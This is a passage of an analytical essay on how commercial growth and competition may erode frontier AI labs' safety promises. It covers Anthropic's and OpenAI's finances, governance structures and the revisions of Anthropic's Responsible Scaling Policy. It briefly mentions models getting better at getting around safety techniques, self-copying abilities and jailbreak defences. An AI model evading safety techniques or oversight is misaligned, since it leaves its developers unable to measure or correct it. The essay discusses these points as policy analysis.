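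The argument is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be greedy or dishonest, but it does require investors to be powerful and impatient. Google was patient with DeepMind for years, and OpenAI's first investors were patient too. Their patience weakened as competition and costs rose, as Hermle and Leicht would expect. A company with a strong lead or loyal customers may also be able to keep some expensive promises.

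Anthropic has since done two things that fit the argument less well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding regulation of frontier models, like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. This is the weaker evidence, because a rule that binds every company wouldn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. Some critics also suspect that regulation would mainly protect established firms. Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use is better evidence. According to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business and safety mission, this refusal led to a government contracting dispute and a court fight. A company that cared only about profit might have given way, although it might also have judged that its reputation was worth more than the contract.

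### Promises made before their cost is known

A company can also make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it costs far more than expected. Suppose a hypothetical lab promises to delay by three months any model that fails a safety test. When a new model brings in $10 million a month, keeping the promise costs $30 million. A few years later, when a new model brings in $1 billion a month, keeping the same promise costs $3 billion.

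A company earns goodwill, and perhaps attracts recruits, when it announces a safety promise, but it has to give something up only if it builds a model dangerous enough to trigger the promise. By then it has had much of the benefit, so it has a reason to weaken the promise even if nobody's values have changed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The usual remedy is to give someone else the power to enforce the promise, through a contract or a law. The early frontier safety frameworks gave no outsider that power, and the companies could revise them.

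Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the 2026 revision of its policy, which dropped the pause commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he had assumed companies would push back against goals they couldn't achieve, and that everyone would treat the first policies as drafts. He warns that a goal can sound good when a company sets it but turn out to have more drawbacks or fewer benefits than expected.

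Karnofsky also describes pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky is defending a change that he led, but this part of his account is embarrassing for his employer, which makes it more believable. A promise that would be damaging to keep can therefore weaken while its text stays the same, if the people running the tests know how much a bad result would hurt the company.

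Labs sometimes abandon promises because they are too hard to keep, rather than for money. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that found nobody can currently protect a model's weights from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. A small lab with no customers would have had the same difficulty.

In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others had taken the pause as a firm promise and said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions and that his earlier writing included "escape clauses" for cases where rivals pressed ahead. That may describe his own views fairly, but the public can rely less on a promise that lasts only as long as the company thinks it wise.

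### Drift in small steps

An organisation can also stop following a rule without deciding to change it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial risk to explain how this happens. He described an organisation as working within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes out of business; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can accept; and if it crosses the third, it risks an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move everyday work towards the third boundary.

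Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. If someone skips one check, usually nothing happens, because the other checks still work. Over time, people may weaken several checks without noticing. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the business made decisions about matters such as schedules, passenger numbers and docking. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could easily see how their decisions combined to make the ship unsafe.

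The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA knew the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had a problem. Engineers made repeated fixes and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which each decision to accept the risk became the standard for the next one. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) rejected the popular story that managers under pressure knowingly overrode safety.

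Drift at an AI lab might mean that it tests one model for twenty weeks, the next for sixteen and the one after that for twelve. Nothing goes wrong, and each time the staff compare their plan with the previous release rather than the original standard. If the framework doesn't specify a number of weeks, nobody has broken a rule.

The comparison with ships and shuttles has limits. A lab might need less time for evaluations because its evaluators have improved, and there is no accepted minimum evaluation time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but it uses Rasmussen's own assumptions, so it shows only that his account is coherent. Drift also comes from pressure to save time and money, which can be as strong in a small organisation as in a large one.

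Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the pressure on safety, but only while they continued. He thought it was more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people know when they are close to it. A capability threshold is an attempt to do this. But Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and that ambiguity leaves room for the gradual reinterpretation that Vaughan described.

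### Dilution through hiring

Growth also changes who works at a lab. These figures are invented and aren't estimates for Anthropic or any other company. Suppose a lab starts with 200 employees, 60% of whom joined mainly because they cared about AI safety. It then hires 5,100 more, 10% of whom joined for that reason. The lab now has 120 + 510 = 630 safety-motivated employees out of 5,300, so their share has fallen from 60% to about 12%.

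A lower share of safety-motivated employees could matter if a promise depends on ordinary staff objecting when someone wants to skip a test. A team of ten would once have had about six people likely to object, and would now have one. But the number of safety-motivated employees has risen more than fivefold, so the lab could do far more safety work. If the early employees now run the company, the average employee's motives may not affect the big decisions much. People's reasons for joining also don't reliably predict what they do later, since someone hired to sell software may come to care about safety and a founder may stop caring.

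A written policy can partly make up for dilution. Anthropic hoped its first RSP would make the importance of safeguards clear to a "large and growing organization". A company of thousands probably needs a document for this, even if twenty founders who agree with each other may not.

### How growth could help

Revenue pays for safety researchers and the compute they use. If a hypothetical lab went from spending 20% of a $50 million budget on safety to spending 5% of a $5 billion budget, the share would fall by three quarters, but the amount would rise from $10 million to $250 million. Critics tend to cite the share, while companies tend to cite the total. The total determines how many tests a lab can run, but the share is a better measure of whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of compute at every racing lab lowers the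 chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. That is a substantial improvement, but a common limit on speed lowers the chance much more.

Customers can also reward safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers to take risks, but notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks data, invents figures or takes actions nobody asked for. A lab that fixes these faults to win the bank's business may also make the model easier to control.

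Safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect other people, so the bank has less reason to pay for them and may even dislike them. Karnofsky mentions customers who complained when Anthropic's safety filters blocked harmless requests, and others who asked for exemptions. Commercial growth may therefore strengthen some safeguards while creating pressure to relax others.

A product launch can also make a company better organised. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company's RSP required strong defences before it could release models above a certain level. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to make them cheap and fast enough for everyday use, and other staff had to handle complaints and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would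 not have achieved this without something like the RSP, but he is less sure that it was worth the effort.

In that case the desire to sell a product helped safety, because the company had to finish the safeguards first. Karnofsky thinks such rules work best when the goal is "ambitious but achievable". When Anthropic's next set of requirements looked out of reach, commercial interests put pressure on the risk assessment instead. Such a rule can therefore help or harm safety, depending on how hard it is to meet.

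Anthropic also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals try to match its safety practices. The company has to stay competitive to do this, since others have little reason to copy a lab that is falling behind. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its RSP.

*Two Anthropics* suggests that the labs may instead have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. METR was also promoting the idea of these policies, which gave the labs a common source. Anthropic probably made it easier for the others to follow, but the dates alone can't show how much of the change it caused. Rivals could also copy a company that loosens its rules, so this influence doesn't always favour safety.

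### What the evidence could show

Several of these arguments imply that companies will weaken their promises as they grow, so we can't tell which argument is right just from seeing a weaker policy. We can learn more from when a company made the change, which promises it kept and what its rivals were doing.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
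| Competition between labs | Labs cut testing or loosen rules soon after a rival catches up | Labs loosen rules while far ahead, or keep them while falling behind |
| Dependence on investors | Labs drop rules that threaten revenue, and labs with patient funding drop fewer | A lab repeatedly gives up large revenues to keep a promise |
| Unknown cost | Labs keep cheap promises, rewrite expensive ones and report results just short of costly thresholds | Expensive promises last as long as cheap ones |
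| Drift | Testing shrinks a little with each release, with no formal decision and no visible harm | Testing stays steady, or changes suddenly after an open decision |
| Dilution | Later hires object less to shortcuts, and promises weaken as they gain influence | The founders themselves make the changes, or later hires object just as often |
| Revenue and customers | Safety staff and compute grow with revenue, and the safeguards that customers value improve most | Safety budgets stall while revenue rises |
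| Race to the top | Rivals copy a specific practice before any government asks for it | Rivals act only under government pressure, or copy each other's retreats |

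## Financial filings: money raised, staff hired and who controls the companies

Most of these arguments depend on how much a company would lose by keeping a promise and who has the power to accept that loss. Regulatory filings are useful evidence on both, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic had to publish a great deal about its finances and ownership before it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from its own announcements and press reports. Google publishes very little about Google DeepMind alone.

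### How large the companies became

By late 2026 OpenAI was asking investors to value it at more than a trillion dollars.

| OpenAI | Funding | Valuation | Revenue | Compute obligations | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | — | No products | Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider | About 100 |
| Late 2023 | About $13 billion from Microsoft in all | $86 billion | About $2 billion a year | — | About 770 |
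| Late 2025 | A $40 billion round that year | $500 billion | Over $20 billion a year | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | About 4,000 |
| Late 2026 | Seeking $20 billion more | Seeking $1.25 trillion | — | — | — |

Anthropic started later and grew even faster.

| Anthropic | Funding | Valuation | Revenue | Compute obligations | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million first round | — | No products | — | Seven founders at the start |
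| 2023 | Up to $6 billion in pledges from Amazon and Google | About $4 billion | About $100 million a year | — | About 160 |
| Late 2025 | A $13 billion round | $183 billion | $1.4 billion in three months | $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud alone | Over 2,000 |
| Late 2026 | About $141 billion in all before listing | $1.75 trillion | $17.0 billion in three months | $895.4 billion | — |

OpenAI's revenue figures, and Anthropic's for 2023, are annual rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's later figures are its actual revenue from July to September. The staff numbers after 2021 come from press reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

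Anthropic's 2026 figures are the most reliable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the revenue and compute totals from the amended prospectus of 2 November, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion by June. ABC News reported that the shares went on sale at $83 each and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

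OpenAI's 2026 figures come only from market reports, relayed in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI had reportedly lowered its target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

The compute totals are also hard to compare. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was Altman's estimate of its plans, while Anthropic's $895.4 billion is the total of signed contracts that run for up to about two decades. Anthropic expects half of that spending to fall due before the end of 2030. It may be able to avoid some of the rest, because contracts worth $213.8 billion depend on conditions such as a partner finding finance, or include a right to cancel before they take effect.

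Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders or separate valuation. Its parent company, Alphabet, groups the cost of developing general AI models with other central expenses and counts income from Gemini under businesses such as search and cloud computing. DeepMind's original British company files annual accounts, which show that turnover rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, when it made its first profit. But nearly all of that turnover came from other Alphabet companies, so the figures mainly reflect what Alphabet chose to pay its own subsidiary. Nobody outside Google can work out what a delayed Gemini release would cost, or whether Google has become less patient with its research lab as spending has grown.

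### How money changed control at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2019 structure let the non-profit's board dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

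An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the crisis is poor evidence that investors overturned a safety decision. There is much stronger evidence that the board's legal power was weaker than it looked, because the directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff stay, and a rival employer with plenty of computing power was ready to hire them.

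Later investors attached written conditions to their funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, reportedly on terms that let investors ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. When the Japanese company SoftBank led the $40 billion round in March 2025, it disclosed that it could cut the investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. These terms are the clearest documentary evidence that money changed how OpenAI was governed, although they concerned its legal form rather than how it tested its models.

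The restructuring ended the 2019 cap on investors' returns. All returns above the cap had been reserved for the non-profit. As an invented example, suppose a company's investors have a combined cap of $300 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the cap but $52 billion from a 26% stake. If it is worth $2 trillion, the non-profit gets $1.7 trillion under the cap but only $520 billion from the stake. Replacing a cap with a stake therefore helps the non-profit if the company does moderately well, and helps investors if AI becomes as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected.

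In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have taken control of the business away from the non-profit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

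OpenAI's agreement with California also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The committee's power is broad, but its independence is less certain. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to deal with this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

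Investors may yet push for further changes. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing after Anthropic did, then delayed it. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. By November, a listing faced another possible obstacle, as falling technology shares and the rising cost of financing data centres were making investors more cautious about AI companies generally.

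### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day. It published the document on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company sets out what it calls a "novel" structure, which separates ownership from control:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
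|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

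The single Class F share gives the founders a majority on most shareholder matters for as long as it exists, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic warns people who buy Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is between 1% and 2% of the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier report that put Dario Amodei's holding at about 2%.

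The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens but does not remove their financial reasons to put profit first. At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who kept a fifth of them would still have about $4 billion. Giving away the shares also wouldn't reduce the founders' voting power, which comes from the separate Class F share.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use that share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic would then divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it slow for shareholders to replace the whole board.

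Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. The Class F share alone is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic takes safety more seriously than other companies, though the trust is more unusual.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' shareholding normally determines who fills the other three seats. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other members were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the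 physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trust had not filled all its seats on the company's board either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, lists three directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the other three until the trust used its power to fill its fourth seat.

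The trust also has no direct say over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose the directors, who supervise the managers, who decide what to release. This might work well against a chief executive who neglected safety for a year, but it would be a slow way to stop a dangerous model due out next week.

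Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such a release decision to the board. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, because it names a committee that can block a release. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

Outsiders can't fully check how the trust could be dissolved. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust. But loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement and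 large majorities of several share classes. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic staff would get special stock, called Class E in the prospectus, with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

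If he is right, the structure gives legal form to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023. The trustees could elect directors to force out Amodei, but a united staff and founding team could defeat them. Whether this would help safety depends on the employees. They may know more about a model's dangers than the trustees, and many joined because of the company's mission. But part of their pay is stock, so unlike the trustees, they benefit personally if the share price rises.

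Reuters journalists writing in KSL describe the structure more favourably, as a way for Anthropic to protect itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it says is best for humanity. Shareholders who disliked an expensive delay could not vote out the board. The trust's power to elect most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

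Both readings can be correct, because they describe protection from different groups. Anthropic's founders have little to fear from outside shareholders, which weakens the argument that investors will force any frontier lab to abandon costly promises. But outside shareholders also can't make the founders keep those promises. The structure lets the founders exercise restraint but does much less to make them do so.

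Outside companies still have other ways to influence Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. Google holds mainly non-voting shares, but a funding contract may give it more influence than a pension fund would have with millions of votes. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini.

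### What Anthropic tells its investors about safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders. They could cite this duty to justify delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, but it doesn't specify when they should do so or how much money they should give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount, which would reduce the money raised from each new share sale.

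Anthropic is more open about danger than most companies selling shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. An AI catastrophe might be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover.

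The amended prospectus also says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI in its safety policy, the RSP. The prospectus explains that this means making two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic had not concluded that any existing model met the definition and was still studying the data. The disclosure matters because, before formally deciding that it had crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic warned outsiders that it might be about to.

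Anthropic also describes its dispute with the US government over military use. It refused to permit every lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic tells investors that, whatever the final ruling, the dispute could damage its reputation, delay sales and make customers demand extra protections.

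The refusal is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a dangerous model, because the dispute concerned what customers may do with a model it was already selling. Holding back a new model would affect every customer.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly while trying to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also makes clear there that it won't slow the whole frontier by itself. His criticism is reasonable, but a prospectus is a poor guide to a company's deepest motives. The company's lawyers want to warn investors about anything that might later cause a loss, and its bankers want people to buy the shares, so neither group has much reason to emphasise sacrifices the company might make.

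### What a month's delay puts at stake

Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If it had finished a new model that autumn and held it back for a month to complete its safeguards, it could have lost at most that monthly amount in sales during the delay, since customers would have kept paying for its older models. The loss could have lasted longer if some customers had moved to a rival and not come back.

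Revenue growth might give a more realistic estimate of the sales lost to a month's delay. Anthropic's revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. If new models brought in all of that increase and a month's delay would have cost a third of it, the loss would be about $1.8 billion. This estimate is rough because customers also buy more of older models over time.

The same upper limit would have been far lower a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue was $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $460 million a month. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion, or about $190 million a month. Anthropic had no product revenue to lose when it held back Claude in 2022.

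A delay is harder to bear, however, when more of the company's spending continues regardless. Higher revenue alone doesn't make it harder, because a month's revenue is always a twelfth of a year's. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months. That averages about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute, while its customers can leave at any time.

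These bills put pressure on Anthropic to keep growing, since it has bought compute for a larger business than it had in September. A delay would leave it with the same bills and less income to pay them, but a month's delay need not endanger the company. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Losing a month's revenue would use up less than 4% of that.

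Anthropic's reported losses can make it look weaker than it is. It had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Its third-quarter operating loss, which excludes that adjustment, was $567 million, and even that included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

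Anthropic was probably under more financial strain relative to its size in the third quarter of 2025 than a year later. It spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. 吕 reports that this was 382% more than a year before, which implies spending of about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or nearly $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. Growth has therefore made a delay about twelve times as expensive, but it has also made Anthropic better able to pay for one, so the company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford to wait a month for safeguards.

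The main damage would be to its position against rivals. Its growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts on new models and discounts in its contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. This gives the company strong reasons to release its next model quickly, even though it has plenty of cash.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes during the third quarter. If only money mattered, paying the fine would be cheaper than delaying a model by even an hour. The fine itself can therefore do little, though the law may still influence companies through publicity, lawsuits and the risk of stricter rules.

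### What filings can't show about a decision

Financial filings show what a company had at stake, but not what its managers thought about it. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's quarterly revenue whether someone asked for another week of testing before a release, who refused, or what reason they gave. The accounts would look much the same whether a model came out late because its safeguards weren't ready or because its engineers needed more time to fix a bug.

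A committee's written powers are also weak evidence of how it behaves. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but if it never does, it might be timid, it might have dealt with only safe models, or it might have persuaded managers to fix problems privately before any vote. Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill's more general complaint that outsiders can't easily judge how well such companies govern themselves, because the companies don't have to publish much.

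Anthropic will have to publish more now that it is a listed company. Regular financial reports will show whether its revenue falls after a delay, and it may have to tell investors about a safety problem large enough to affect its share price. But it would rarely have to report a decision to shorten a test by a few days, and the gradual drift that Rasmussen described would happen through decisions like that. Outsiders would need internal messages, meeting records or witnesses' accounts to connect such a decision to money.

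## Policy texts: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a log of changes, so there is a record of what it had promised at each date. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In the biggest revision, in February 2026, it dropped its pause commitment.

### Version 1.0: stop when safeguards fall behind

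In the first RSP, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

- **ASL-1** was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program.
- **ASL-2** was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, here.
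- **ASL-3** was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
- **ASL-4** had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures covered the risk of merely having the model, since someone might steal it. At ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state could not do so without significant expense. Deployment measures covered the risk of people using the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, world-class experts had to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and fail.

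To catch dangerous models early, Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic intended the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. For example, if danger starts at 60 units, the warning level is 10. A model with 9 units doesn't trigger the warning, but it is tested again by the time it reaches 36, which is above the warning level and still well below 60.

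If a test gave a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume only after putting the measures in place, or after showing that the test was too cautious and updating the policy. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the RSP.

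The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic could imagine loosening it in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But it ruled out ordinary competition as a reason to loosen the policy. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

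### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: fewer numbers and narrower security

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed little risk.

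Anthropic then changed some of the rules it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day as the review, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had left its teams less time to improve the tests, and that nobody could yet measure the buffer reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody can check an informal forecast the way an outsider with the test dates could have checked a three-month deadline.

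Another change in version 2.0 made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was safely below each threshold, and to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't. In May 2025, this rule led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, without being certain that the model needed them. Version 2.0 was looser on self-replication. Under version 1.0, a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks would have triggered ASL-3, but similar abilities now led only to more testing and faster preparation.

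Anthropic also turned the emergency exception into a much broader competitor clause. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. It put the clause in a footnote and left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes.

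In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before training models at the one below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic had partly kept the original promise by setting a new threshold in 2.1 for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. But it had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards for such a model, and nearly a year later it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

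Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, shortly before the ASL-3 safeguards came into use. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covered anyone who had continuing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal a model.

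Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The second was that few employees could steal the weights. But one thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model. In version 1.0, Anthropic had treated a stolen ASL-3 model as a significant risk of catastrophe.

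By version 2.2, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause, and the changelog doesn't mention the removal. It kept only softer promises to rehearse a pause and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that one might happen. The deletion is small, but the original promise was the one most directly about growth. A company that plans its finances so it can afford to pause has to be careful about signing long compute contracts like those Anthropic later signed.

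### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought every developer should do.

| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
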